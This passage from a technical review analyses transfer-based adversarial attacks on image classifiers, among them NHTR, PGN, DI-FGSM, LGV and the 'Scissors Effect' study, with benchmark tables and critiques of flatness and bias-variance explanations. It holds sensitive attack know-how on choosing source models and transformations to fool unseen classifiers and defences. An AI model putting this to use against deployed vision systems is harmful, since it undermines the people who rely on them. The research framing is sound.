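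In 2025 Long, Tian and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Negative Hessian Trace Regularization*, turned to the third measure. For a random vector $v$ whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $v^{\top}Hv$ equals the trace, and three values of the loss give an estimate of $v^{\top}Hv$:

$$v^{\top} H v \approx \frac{J(x+hv) + J(x-hv) - 2J(x)}{h^2}$$

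Long and colleagues penalise the negative of the trace, hence the name NHTR, because the trace is negative near a peak and penalising it directly would make the peak sharper. They also replace the random vector with the direction of the gradient, arguing that curvature is high there. The attack therefore measures curvature along that direction only and no longer estimates the full trace. Its final objective is a weighted average of the loss at three points: a starting point, one slightly uphill of it and one slightly downhill. The attack computes this average for 20 random neighbours of the current image.

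The claim that the trace is negative near a maximum also fails for some networks. In a network of linear layers and rectified linear units, such as Inception-v3, each logit is a linear function of the image except at creases, where its slope changes abruptly. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so between creases the exact trace is zero or positive, even right beside a peak. All the downward curvature is at the creases, where second derivatives do not exist. A finite difference computed from three losses includes the effect of a crease if the points lie on both sides of it, so the measured curvature depends heavily on the spacing $h$.

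Long and colleagues compared these attacks on 1,000 photographs, with a budget of 16 and ten steps. The table shows the average transfer rate, in percent, to five ordinary target models. Two of the targets are transformers, and two are convolutional networks, in most cases from different families than the source. The ANDA attack models a probability distribution over perturbations.

| Attack | Source: Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B |
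|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 31.2 | 33.4 | 29.9 | 41.3 |
| RAP | 53.8 | 57.1 | 62.9 | 58.3 |
| PGN | 64.1 | 66.5 | 69.3 | 62.9 |
| ANDA | 63.6 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 63.1 |
| NHTR | 69.7 | 72.3 | 78.8 | 67.8 |

Every attack is tested with the same photographs, budget and target models, but the amount of computation differs. NHTR computes 60 gradients per step and MI-FGSM computes one. The other attacks ran with the settings from their own papers. ANDA, which Long and colleagues do not count among the flatness-seeking attacks, did about as well as PGN with every source. The experiments lack a control attack that averages 60 gradients from random neighbours without a flatness term. It would still favour flat regions to some extent, as the expansion shows, but the comparison would show how much the explicit penalty adds.

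### What the transferability bound proves

In 2024 Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory*, asked whether flat adversarial images necessarily transfer better, and answered no. They study the gap $\Delta$, the target loss minus the source loss. In the notation used here, with $\delta$ for the perturbation and $C$ for a constant between 0 and 1, their theorem bounds the average squared gap over photographs:

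$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\,\Delta(x+\delta)^2 \le\ & \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x)^2 + C\,\|\delta\|^2\,\|\nabla \Delta(x)\|^2\big] \\
&+ (1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\delta\|^2\,\|\nabla J(x+\delta)\|^2\big] \\
&+ 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\delta\|^2 \sum_i \Big|\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial x_i^2}(x+\delta)\Big|\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line measures how much the two models differ on the original photographs, and flattening the loss around the adversarial image does not reduce it. The second line contains the gradient norm, which Fan and colleagues use to define flatness, and the third contains the second derivatives. An image with a small gradient can have large second derivatives, so a small gradient norm does not by itself make the bound small.

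The function $\sin(x^2)$ illustrates the difference between flat and sharp maxima. It has peaks of height 1 at $x \approx 1.25$ and $x \approx 2.80$. The gradient is zero at both, but the second derivative is about −6 at the first and −31 at the second. Moving 0.1 away from the top lowers the function by about 0.03 at the first peak and 0.15 at the second. An attack that checked the gradient only at the maximum could not distinguish the two peaks.

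The theorem is less informative about real attacks than this suggests, because it requires a small perturbation. With a budget of 16, the perturbation of a 299 by 299 pixel colour image can have a squared length of about 1,056 on a 0–1 scale. A gradient of length 1 would then allow the two losses to differ by more than 30, and a bound that loose can fall a long way without the true gap changing.

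The theorem also assumes that the source model is built from rectified linear units. Between creases, the second derivative for a pixel is then the variance of that pixel's effect on the logits, with each class weighted by its probability. This variance is close to zero if the model gives one wrong class nearly all the probability. The argument against flatness therefore depends on a third line that can almost vanish by the end of a successful attack.

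A small gap is also not the same as transfer. The gap is small for most unaltered photographs, because both losses are low. The target loss is at least the source loss minus the size of the gap, so an attacker needs a high source loss as well. (Fan and colleagues print a lower bound on the squared target loss that can't be right, because it can grow as the bound on the gap becomes looser.)

The bound that Zheng and colleagues derived includes terms for the error on the source models, the difference between source and target, and the sharpness of the loss at the adversarial image. Under this bound too, a flat maximum can fail to transfer if the source models are unlike the target. Their attack therefore chooses source models with different weaknesses and computes a separate reverse perturbation for each. In their ablation experiments, flatter maxima and more diverse source models both improved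 transfer.

Fan and colleagues also built an attack, TPA, which penalises the average gradient norm at random neighbours of the image. They argue that this controls the second derivatives too, since a gradient that is small everywhere nearby cannot change quickly. They report that TPA transfers better than earlier attacks. However, *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2025) later found that PGN transferred better than TPA from all three source models, even though TPA is closer to the theory. From Inception-v3, for example, the average transfer rate to seven other models was 58.4% for PGN and 54.9% for TPA.

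### Deceptive flatness and the choice of neighbours

Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that RAP can miss a wider flat region if its radius or its inner steps are too small, and that PGN can end up on a small level patch surrounded by steep slopes, which they call deceptive flatness. They suspect that the loss function itself can create such patches, for instance where it saturates. As a remedy, they penalise a weighted sum of the first two measures, $\beta D_\xi + (1-\beta)G_\xi$.

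If the attack computed exact values, the sum would add little protection. The largest drop cannot exceed $G_\xi$, so an image with a small $G_\xi$ has no steep slopes within the radius. Deceptive flatness must come from steep slopes outside the radius, or from ones inside it that the attack missed because it computes only a few gradients. A larger radius or more samples would address these problems more directly than the sum does.

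Existing attacks find a nearby point with low loss by stepping against the current gradient. Peng and colleagues object that in a rugged region this leads to the steepest spot nearby, and raising the loss there may do little for the rest of the surface. Their attack, ResPA, keeps a running average of past gradients and steps along the difference between the current gradient and that average, so it tests the loss in the direction in which the gradient has recently changed. Its average transfer rate to the seven other models was only 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points higher than PGN's, depending on the source model.

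Flatness can also cost height. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* compares plots of the source loss around images from several attacks. Averaging over random neighbours gave a flatter surface than momentum alone. PGN flattened it further but reached a lower maximum. The paper attributes the loss of height to the random samples, whose average gradient points only roughly towards higher ground. Its own method, GGS, draws each sample in the direction of the previous sample's gradient, with a random distance for each pixel:

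$$\hat{x}_i = x + |p_i|\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{i-1})$$

Here $p_i$ is random noise and $g_{i-1}$ is the gradient at the previous sample. According to the paper, the attack reaches maxima that are flat and high.

That result is hard to fit into the theory of the gradient penalty. PGN takes its extra gradient downhill of the image, which amounts to penalising a large gradient norm. As long as the gradient changes little between samples, GGS takes its gradients uphill, which by the same expansion with the sign reversed amounts to rewarding a large gradient norm. NHTR takes gradients on both sides, so the two effects cancel. All three attacks reportedly transfer much better than MI-FGSM. They all average many gradients from around the image before each step, and this may matter more than the form of flatness each one is designed to find.

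A direct test of the premise would run a single attack from many random starts on the same photograph and compare the end points. If the premise holds, then among end points with nearly equal source loss and perturbation norm, the flatter ones should have a higher target loss. Comparing two different attacks can't show this, because the attacks differ in much more than the flatness of their end points.

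### What loss-surface plots leave out

Papers on flatness often support their claims with a picture. It shows the loss as a surface above a plane, with the adversarial image at the centre and two directions, $u$ and $v$, as axes:

$$f(a, b) = J(x' + a\,u + b\,v)$$

The plot shows only two of an image's roughly 150,000 dimensions. If the axes are random, they almost certainly miss the directions in which the loss changes most. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/388 with the gradient, so the surface looks hundreds of times less steep than it is. The plot understates curvature even more. If the loss has a curvature of −100 in one direction and none in the others, the average curvature along a random direction is about −0.0007, so an extremely sharp maximum can look flat.

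For each of 500 photographs, Gubri and colleagues use the plane through the original and two adversarial images, one from an ordinary source model and one from their own method, instead of random axes. They plot the source and target losses on this plane, averaged over the photographs. The ordinary model's loss has a high, narrow maximum, while their method's has a broad one. When the target has the same architecture, its loss contours look like a slightly shifted version of the broad source surface, which fits their hypothesis. But the plane depends on which two attacks are compared, and the average does not show how many of the photographs follow the pattern.

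The budget causes another problem. Gubri and colleagues limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation for these plots, so the permitted images form a disk in the plane. The usual budget instead limits the change to each pixel, which forms a box. An adversarial image typically has many pixels at their limits, so moving in almost any direction pushes some of them too far. Much of the surface around the image therefore represents images the attack could not have chosen, and the slope there doesn't affect whether the image is a maximum under the budget.

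### Flatness in the space of weights

The *LGV* experiments changed the source model instead of the attack. Gubri and colleagues took a trained ResNet-50 and continued training it for ten epochs (passes through the training data) at a high, constant learning rate, saving its weights four times per epoch. Each step of the attack used a different one of the 40 saved models. They also tried a single model with the average of all 40 sets of weights. The table gives the trace of the Hessian with respect to the weights, and the transfer rates to two target models at a budget of 4.

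| Source | Trace | To ResNet-152 | To Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 16,258 | 29.6% | 5.3% |
| Average of the saved weights | 1,837 | 63.9% | 12.2% |
| 40 saved models in turn | 4,295 (each) | 85.5% | 25.3% |

The averaged model is the flattest and transfers far better than the ordinary one. Its adversarial images also lie on flatter maxima in image space. Using the 40 saved models in turn works better still, although each is sharper than the averaged model. Each saved model alone is generally a worse source than the ordinary ResNet-50, despite having a trace about a quarter as large. Flatness in weight space is therefore not enough, and most of the advantage of the 40 models must come from using them together. Gubri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and attribute the rest of the gain to the particular ways the saved weights differ from one another.

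A preliminary experiment also bears on the idea that randomness helps attacks escape poor maxima. Adding fresh random noise to the ordinary model's weights at every step raised transfer to all eight targets, by 1.1 to 20.8 percentage points, but adding random noise directly to the gradients did not raise it at any strength tested. To help, the noise had to pass through the model, where its effect on the gradient depends on what the network has learned.

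In *Going Further* (2023), Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon examined why source models often work better if their training stops early. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs and divided the learning rate by ten after epoch 50 and again after epoch 100. For each of nine target models, transfer peaked between epochs 51 and 55, just after the first cut. The sharpness of the training loss dropped abruptly at the same time. As training continued, sharpness slowly rose again and transfer declined.

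To go beyond this correlation, they trained the same network with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which lowers the worst training loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights. With the same attack and targets, the average transfer rate was 79.7%, compared with 56.7% after full ordinary training and 70.5% at the best epoch of ordinary training. A neighbourhood eight times larger than SAM's original setting improved transfer further but made the model less accurate on unaltered images.

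This is better evidence that flatness helps than the comparisons between attacks, because only the training method changed. But it concerns flat models, not flat maxima in image space, and SAM may change what a network learns in other ways. On ImageNet, attacks from a source model trained to resist very small attacks transferred better to five of ten targets than those from the SAM model with the large neighbourhood. Against one vision transformer, their transfer rate was 17.4%, compared with 4.0% for the SAM model.

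The declining curves in *Going Further* run over training epochs, with the attack fixed at 50 steps of a tenth of the budget each. They show that a source model can be trained for too long, but not whether an attack can run for too long. The *LGV* experiments used the same 50 steps, which Gubri and colleagues had chosen on separate validation data for both the ordinary, sharp model and the 40 flatter ones. They found no reason to stop the attack after the customary ten steps, even on the sharp model.

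## Where transformations raise transfer and where they lower it

Random resizing and padding often more than doubled the plain attack's transfer rate in the experiments that introduced the method. Those experiments used ordinary networks as source models, one at a time or in groups. The same transformation usually lowers the transfer rate when the source is a single adversarially trained network, which has been trained on attacked images to resist them.

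### The original experiment

Xie and colleagues took 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all seven test networks labelled correctly. They attacked four ordinary networks with a budget of 15, steps of 1 and a transformation probability $p$ of 0.5. The table shows the percentage of images that each network mislabelled when the source was Inception-v3. The network in the last column was trained partly on adversarial images made on other models.

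| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 64.6 | 23.5 | 21.7 | 8.0 |
| I-FGSM | 99.9 | 14.8 | 8.9 | 3.3 |
| DI-FGSM | 99.9 | 35.5 | 21.4 | 5.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 36.6 | 27.5 | 8.9 |
| DI-FGSM with momentum | 99.9 | 63.9 | 47.9 | 14.3 |

All four iterative attacks fooled the source equally often, so the source success rate gives no hint of how differently they transfer.

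Used on its own, DI-FGSM did no better than FGSM against ResNet-152. But with ResNet-152 as the source and Inception-v3 as the target, DI-FGSM had a success rate of 53.8%, compared with 34.4% for FGSM. Since FGSM already uses nearly the whole perturbation budget, DI-FGSM's advantage in this case must come from a better direction. Xie and colleagues did not report the perturbation norms, so part of DI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM could still come from a larger perturbation.

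The gains from momentum and transformations are roughly additive. Against Inception-v4, transformations alone added 20.7 percentage points to I-FGSM, momentum alone added 21.8, and the two together added 49.1. From ResNet-152 to Inception-v3, the gains were 33.0, 29.3 and 58.1 points. If both methods worked by getting the attack past the same poor maxima, combining them should add much less than the sum of their separate gains. This is only suggestive evidence that they work differently, because percentage points are not a natural scale for adding effects.

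Transformations also helped the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has a different objective from sign-step attacks and does not reduce the gradient to its sign. When Xie and colleagues added them, its transfer rate from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 rose from 5.7% to 16.8%.

### Higher transfer, lower source success

When the attack used a single source network, its success rate on that network stayed near 100%. The success rate on the source networks did change when Xie and colleagues attacked six networks at once, by averaging their logits, and tested the images on a seventh.

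| Held-out target | Source success, I-FGSM | Source success, DI-FGSM | Transfer, I-FGSM | Transfer, DI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 96.6 | 88.9 | 43.7 | 69.9 |
| ResNet-152 | 96.2 | 87.7 | 25.4 | 51.7 |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | 97.0 | 91.7 | 12.9 | 36.3 |

Xie and colleagues then varied $p$ from 0 to 1. As $p$ rose, the transfer rate rose and success on the source models fell. A small $p$ raised transfer a lot and lowered success on the source models only slightly. They recommend $p = 1$ against a target unlike any known network, and a moderate value if the attack must also work on the source models.

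This trade-off fits poorly with the idea that transformations help an attack escape poor local maxima and reach higher ones, because a higher source loss would normally come with more errors on the source models, not fewer. The trade-off is easier to explain if the attack is maximizing a different function, in which the untransformed image has less weight as $p$ grows.

Source success may fall partly because the optimisation is unfinished. Raising the number of steps from 15 to 31, with the step size still at 1, improved both source success and transfer for DI-FGSM. With momentum added, extra steps no longer improved transfer to adversarially trained targets. Xie and colleagues also tried proportionately more, smaller steps, which improved source success but left the transfer rate of DI-FGSM about the same. Dong and colleagues had found that the same kind of change lowers the transfer rate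 of I-FGSM.

Xie and colleagues also reran a 2017 competition between attacks and defences. Adding transformations to the momentum attack raised its average success rate from 66.4% to 73.0%. Success rose from 45.7% to 69.8% against one of the three leading defences, which resized and padded images at random. An attack computed through resizing has an obvious advantage against that defence, but success also rose from 14.9% to 20.0% against one that removes noise with a network, and from 46.6% to 64.4% against one that combines compression, rotation, shifting and zooming.

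### The current comparison

Researchers later proposed many more transformations, usually testing each against a few baselines they chose themselves. In a 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran 19 of these attacks under the same conditions. They used an ordinary ResNet-50 to craft adversarial examples from 1,000 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Nearly every attack used momentum and took ten steps of size 1.6 within a perturbation budget of 16. They then tested the examples on three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences.

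The published averages include the source model, which inflates them, so the table also gives separate averages for the seven ordinary targets and the five defences, calculated from the individual results. DIM is the benchmark's name for diverse inputs, and TIM is the attack that convolves the gradient. DEM, an early extension of DIM, averages gradients over several resizing factors. OPS combines transformations with random perturbations of the image.

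| Attack | Ordinary targets | Defences | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (baseline) | 34.3 | 31.5 | 38.3 |
| TIM | 31.1 | 37.7 | 38.8 |
| MaskBlock | 39.9 | 32.8 | 41.8 |
| SIM | 48.5 | 36.5 | 47.9 |
| DIM | 50.9 | 38.1 | 49.6 |
| Admix | 61.1 | 41.7 | 56.6 |
| DEM | 76.4 | 50.2 | 68.1 |
| BSR | 84.5 | 54.3 | 74.0 |
| L2T | 85.5 | 59.2 | 76.4 |
| OPS | 96.5 | 82.0 | 91.2 |

Every transformation attack beat the momentum baseline on the published average. TIM was the only one in the table to do worse than the baseline on ordinary targets, but it did better against defences, which Dong and colleagues designed it to attack. The figures for defences need care because the benchmark counts every wrong label as a success. The adversarially trained target mislabelled about 40% of images even under the weakest attacks, and presumably mislabels many of them without an attack.

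Newer attacks do not always transfer better than older ones. The benchmark lists attacks roughly by date, and seven of the 15 listed after DEM have a lower average than DEM. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to unfair comparisons in papers that left out relevant baselines or compared a new transformation with attacks that only modify the gradient, which are often weaker. The ranking also depends on the task. In their 300-step tests of targeted attacks, L2T averaged 56.6% and OPS 37.7%.

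The benchmark does not hold computation equal across attacks, so an attack may rank higher because it averages more copies per step rather than because its transformation is better. Wang and colleagues ask future papers to report how much computation each attack uses. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) proposes a common measure of how many copies an attack averages, so that comparisons can separate the effect of the number of copies from the effect of the transformation's design.

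Because these results all come from one ordinary source model, they leave open whether transformations help with other kinds of source.

### Adversarially trained source models

Jiang and Chen tested this in *The Scissors Effect* by keeping the attack fixed and changing the source model. Their two main source models were ResNet-50 networks, one trained normally and the other adversarially with a budget of 4. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with momentum, a budget of 16 and ten steps of 2, either without diverse inputs or with a transformation at every step ($p = 1$). The table gives transfer rates, in percent, to four ordinary networks.

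| Source and attack | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | ConvNeXt-B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no transformation | 51.9 | 34.9 | 40.9 | 48.3 | 44.0 |
| Ordinary, $p = 1$ | 66.5 | 49.2 | 54.1 | 64.6 | 58.6 |
| Adversarially trained, no transformation | 86.0 | 82.3 | 68.6 | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| Adversarially trained, $p = 1$ | 80.9 | 75.5 | 55.5 | 50.7 | 65.7 |

Transformations raised transfer to every target from the ordinary source and lowered it from the adversarially trained one. The two curves move steadily apart as $p$ increases. In a similar run at $p = 0.5$, the mean transfer rate was 55.6% from the ordinary source and 71.8% from the adversarially trained one, so the latter was still the better choice for an attacker even with the transformation on. The drop in transfer matters more for someone testing a defence, who may judge a network safer than it is because the attack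 was needlessly weak.

Xie and colleagues could not have seen this reversal in their single-source experiments, because they crafted those images only on ordinary networks. Their groups of six networks included some adversarially trained ones, and transformations helped with those groups. Jiang and Chen did not test mixed groups.

To isolate the effect of adversarial training, they also compared six versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the budget used in that training. The target was Swin-B.

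| Training budget | No transformation | $p = 1$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 41.2 | 54.2 | +13.0 |
| 0.5 | 88.4 | 82.9 | −5.5 |
| 1 | 86.0 | 79.1 | −6.9 |
| 2 | 78.4 | 65.9 | −12.5 |
| 4 | 62.2 | 51.3 | −10.9 |
| 8 | 44.4 | 37.8 | −6.6 |

Without any transformation, even slight adversarial training more than doubled the transfer rate, a far larger gain than transformations gave the ordinary network. Against another target, ViT-B, transformations made no clear difference at training budgets of 0.5 and 1, and lowered transfer at budgets of 2 and above. The budget at which transformations stop helping therefore depends partly on the target.

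The reversal also appeared when Jiang and Chen added diverse inputs to ten attacks, including Admix, SIA, BSR and PGN. Transfer to Swin-B fell in all ten cases with the adversarially trained source and rose in nine with the ordinary one. The attacks share their test images and much of their design, so Jiang and Chen estimate that the ten results are equivalent to only four or five independent ones. The changes were also smaller, with pooled estimates of −3.9 percentage points for the adversarially trained source and +0.8 for the ordinary one. These runs used a different software library with other default settings. The same momentum attack from the adversarially trained source to Swin-B scored 68.6% in one library and 42.2% in the other, so absolute rates from different papers are barely comparable.

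Some transformations may not cause this harm. In the same set of results, without diverse inputs, attacks from the adversarially trained source transferred at 46.1% with SIA and 44.3% with Admix, compared with 42.2% with momentum alone. These differences are small and have no error estimates.

### Bias and variance

Jiang and Chen explain the reversal by how much a network's gradient changes between nearly identical images. They measure this with local gradient consistency. If $g(x)$ is the gradient at a photograph and $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_5$ are random changes of at most 1 to each pixel value, the consistency is

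$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \cos\big(g(x),\, g(x+\xi_k)\big)$$

On ImageNet it was about 0.64 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.98 for the adversarially trained one. A large component of the ordinary network's gradient therefore changes even when the picture barely changes.

The explanation has four steps:

1. Split the gradient into a stable part, the signal, and a part that varies between nearby images, the noise. Only the signal is likely to be useful against other models.
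2. Averaging gradients over several transformed copies cancels some of the noise. This reduces the variance.
3. Resizing also blends neighbouring pixels, which turns the average gradient away from the original signal. This is the bias.
4. If the original gradient is noisy, the reduction in variance is worth more than the bias costs. If it is already stable, there is little noise to remove and the bias does net harm.

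A simple model makes the trade-off exact. Let $\rho$ be the squared length of the signal divided by the expected squared length of the noise. Let $c$ be the cosine between the signal before and after resizing, and let $k$ be the factor by which resizing and averaging multiply the ratio of noise to signal. The alignment of the attack's direction with the original signal is then

$$A_{\text{plain}} = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\rho+1}}, \qquad A_{\text{transformed}} = c\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\rho+k}}$$

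If $k$ is less than $c^2$, the transformation improves the alignment exactly when

$$\rho < \frac{c^2-k}{1-c^2}$$

For example, if $c = 0.9$ and $k = 0.1$, the threshold is about 3.7. The transformation then raises the alignment from 0.71 to 0.86 at $\rho = 1$, the value measured for the ordinary ResNet-50, and lowers it from 0.99 to 0.90 at $\rho = 37$, the value for the adversarially trained one.

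Jiang and Chen then measured the bias and the variance on 15 networks, using 20 transformed copies of each image. In the table, the variance ratio is the variance of the gradient averaged over the 20 copies, divided by the variance of a single ordinary gradient. The displacement is the length of the difference between the average gradient and the original gradient, divided by the length of the original.

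| Source model | Signal to noise, $\rho$ | Variance ratio | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 1.0 | 0.057 | 0.93 |
| ViT-B/16, ordinary | 10.1 | 0.516 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-50, training budget 4 | 37.3 | 1.384 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, training budget 8 | 0.4 | 0.027 | 0.95 |
| ViT-B, training budget 8 | 6,502 | 134.5 | 0.59 |

The variance ratio was below 1 for all six ordinary networks and above 1 for eight of the nine adversarially trained ones. A ratio above 1 means the random transformations introduced more variation than the averaging removed. The displacement, which is the drawback of averaging, was similar in the two groups, with means of 0.98 and 0.85, so the groups differ mainly in how much they benefit from averaging.

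A weakness of these measurements is that they average gradients over 20 copies, while DI-FGSM uses one copy per step. Averaging 20 independent gradients would by itself reduce the variance ratio to 0.05, so the 0.057 for the ordinary ResNet-50 is no better than 20 slightly noisy copies would give without any resizing. For a single copy, the ratio is 20 times larger, or about 1.1 for ResNet-50 and 10 for ViT-B/16. Yet transformations raised transfer from ViT-B/16 by 13 percentage points in a later experiment. Momentum could recover some of the reduction by averaging over successive steps, but it averages ordinary gradients too. Jiang and Chen acknowledge the mismatch and say the measurements compare the two groups' gradients but don't explain what causes the change in transfer.

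The ResNet-50 with a training budget of 8 is a counterexample to this explanation. It has a noisy gradient, a low variance ratio and an ordinary displacement, so transformations should raise its transfer, but they lower its transfer to Swin-B by 6.6 percentage points.

The model also predicted poorly. Jiang and Chen took a version that allows for random transformations, estimated its constants on real networks, and applied it to seven networks they had not yet used as sources. It predicted harm for all seven and was right about two. The simplest version wrongly assumes that a resized copy's gradient is close to a fixed linear function of the original gradient. The error in that approximation was at least as long as the original gradient.

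SSA is an attack that adds noise to the image and randomly rescales its frequency components. Adding diverse inputs to SSA lowered transfer from the adversarially trained source by 15.6 percentage points, the largest drop among the ten attacks. This drop would fit the model if SSA made gradients more consistent, and Jiang and Chen also predicted this before testing it. SSA made gradients less consistent, and they leave the result unexplained.

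### Resizing and translation

The diverse inputs transformation changes an image's size and its position in the frame. Jiang and Chen tested the two changes separately and together, with six source models and three targets. The table gives mean transfer rates in percent.

| Source models | Neither | Resizing only | Translation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.3 | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
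| Adversarially trained | 73.5 | 64.0 | 71.4 | 61.5 |

For the adversarially trained sources, resizing lowered transfer by 9.5 percentage points when the position was fixed and 9.9 when it varied, an average of 9.7. Translation, which moves the picture, lowered it by 2.3 points on average. For ordinary sources, both transformations raised transfer, translation by an average of 8.5 points and resizing by an average of 4.4.

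This fits the idea that blending pixels causes the bias, since moving a picture by whole pixels blends nothing. As expected, bicubic interpolation, which preserves more fine detail than the usual bilinear kind, roughly halved the drop in transfer for the adversarially trained source, from 10.4 to 5.1 percentage points. Smoothing the gradient directly with TIM's convolution lowered transfer more than resizing did. Transfer from the same source to Swin-B fell from 67.6% to 49.2%.

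In their main experiments, Jiang and Chen shrink the picture to between 90% and 100% of its width and pad it back to its original size, while Xie and colleagues enlarge it. Jiang and Chen's separate test of resizing and translation used enlargement, because a picture that fills its frame has no room to move. When resizing and translation were both random, as usual, enlargement lowered transfer from the adversarially trained sources by 14.2 percentage points and shrinking lowered it by 9.1. The drop is therefore not a side effect of shrinking, and may be larger with Xie and colleagues' transformation.

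Results on CIFAR-10 are harder to reconcile with the bias explanation. If displacing the gradient causes the harm, a gentler resize should cause less harm. Across nine adversarially trained sources, resizing lowered transfer by an average of 7.7 percentage points when it shrank the image by at most one pixel out of 32, and by 8.1 points when it could shrink the image to 60% of its width. With ordinary sources, transfer fell at both extremes and was nearly unchanged in between. Jiang and Chen say they cannot explain why the harm does not grow with the strength of the transformation.

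### Measurements along the run

To connect the gradients to the outcome, Jiang and Chen ran ten-step attacks on 500 photographs, with and without transformations, for eight pairs of source and target models. During the attacks, they recorded how closely the signs of the source and target gradients matched, the target loss, and the target's margin between the true class and another class.

For all eight pairs, adding transformations moved the average sign match, the target loss and the transfer rate in the same direction. The link was weaker for individual images. The margin over the whole run was the best indicator of whether transformations would change an image's outcome, with a median correlation of 0.34, or about 12% of the variance.

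However, the target loss and margin are poor evidence about the cause. They measure how well the attack is doing on the target, so they are almost guaranteed to correlate somewhat with the final label. The match of signs is more informative because it describes the direction of the attack. Its median correlation was 0.22.

### Predicting the effect

Under Jiang and Chen's rule, an attacker uses no transformations if the source model's average gradient consistency is above 0.92, and otherwise applies them with $p = 0.8$. They fixed the threshold and recorded predictions for seven new ImageNet source models before running the attacks. The predicted direction was right for all seven, although for one adversarially trained network the drop in transfer was too small to distinguish from zero.

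That test is less demanding than it sounds, because anyone who knew how the networks had been trained could have made the same seven predictions. The five ordinary sources gained between 9.8 and 23.3 percentage points, while the two adversarially trained ones lost 2.2 and 0.8. Over 27 combinations of network and dataset, the consistency rule and a rule based only on the type of training were each right 21 times. The measurement could still be useful for a network whose training is unknown, but Jiang and Chen had no such case to test.

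The rule has other failures:

- Applied to each image separately instead of to the model as a whole, it lost 7.4 and 6.4 percentage points on the two ordinary networks nearest the threshold.
- On CIFAR-10 the threshold falls among the ordinary networks, whose consistency ranges from 0.87 to 0.94. The rule switches transformations off for two of the four, and is wrong to do so for one of them.
- The ResNet-50 with a training budget of 8 has a consistency of 0.80, so the rule recommends transformations that harm it.

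On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, transformations changed the transfer rate by only −0.1 to +1.5 percentage points across seven source models, one ordinary and six adversarially trained, so there was little for the rule to predict. It was right for three of the seven models, and for five with much stronger shrinking, though the changes remained small.

Image size may be one reason, though CIFAR-10 images are just as small and show a clear reversal. Another may be that every CIFAR-100 target was adversarially trained. On CIFAR-10, transformations lowered transfer from one adversarially trained source to an ordinary VGG-16 by 6.8 percentage points, but barely changed transfer to an adversarially trained target. On ImageNet, they raised transfer from an ordinary ResNet-50 to Swin-B by 13.0 points, but to adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 by only 1.1 to 1.3.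 The size of the effect thus depends on the target as well as the source.

Jiang and Chen rank the strength of their claims in a similar order. Their main claim is the reversal, which they limit to ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and adversarial training against small changes to each pixel. They offer the bias and variance account as a candidate explanation, and use the rule partly to test it.

### Transformations and local maxima

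A drop in transfer of 10 percentage points means that transformations also change the attack's direction in a way that can hurt. If they only removed poor maxima or steered the attack around them, they would not affect transfer from a source model without such maxima.

The usual explanation can account for part of this. Adversarially trained networks may have smoother loss surfaces with fewer local maxima specific to one network, so a transformation has its usual drawbacks but few of its benefits. The two explanations also overlap for ordinary networks. If a gradient changes direction sharply when pixel values change by 1, the loss surface is bumpy, and averaging over nearby images flattens the bumps whether they are described as noise or as maxima.

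If transformations help by making the gradient less noisy, the benefit should begin at the first step, whereas an attack can only get stuck in a local maximum after it has moved. Jiang and Chen measured how well the signs of the source and target gradients matched at the unaltered photograph, averaging the source's gradient over 20 transformed copies. Transformations improved the match for all three pairs with an ordinary source, by 0.005 on average. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 400 more matching signs out of 150,528. Escaping a local maximum cannot explain this improvement, because the attack had not yet moved. But the improvement is small and did not indicate which images would change their outcome, so it may explain little of the gain in transfer.

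One could compare the two accounts more directly by applying transformations only in the first three steps of an attack on an ordinary source, or only in the last three. If transformations work mainly by freeing a stalled attack, they should help more in the last three steps. The source loss and the stationarity measure $c(x)$ would show whether the attack had stalled, which the transfer rate and target loss cannot show.

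## Reading a loss curve over attack steps

A loss curve can show whether an attack is still making progress only on the function plotted. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) still defines the standard transfer attack as a fixed number of sign steps that raise the source loss, with no term for any other model. The source loss can therefore rise or level off regardless of whether transfer improves. An attack that uses input transformations maximizes the loss on transformed inputs, which a curve of the loss on the untransformed input doesn't show.

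### What to record

To compare the plain attack with DI-FGSM, an experimenter would run both on the same photographs with the same budget, step size and number of steps. Before the first step and after every later one, the program should save six quantities for each image:

- the source loss, $J(x_t, y)$;
- the transformed loss for one draw, $J(T_t(x_t), y)$, where $T_t$ is a fresh random transformation;
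- the averaged transformed loss, over perhaps 50 transformations drawn in advance and reused at every step;
- the target loss, on a model that played no part in tuning the attack;
- the norm of the perturbation, for instance its root mean square change per pixel value;
- the cosine similarity of the last two steps.

The program should compute the transformed losses on the plain attack's images too, even though that attack uses no transformations. Otherwise the comparison would be between the plain attack's source loss and the other attack's transformed loss.

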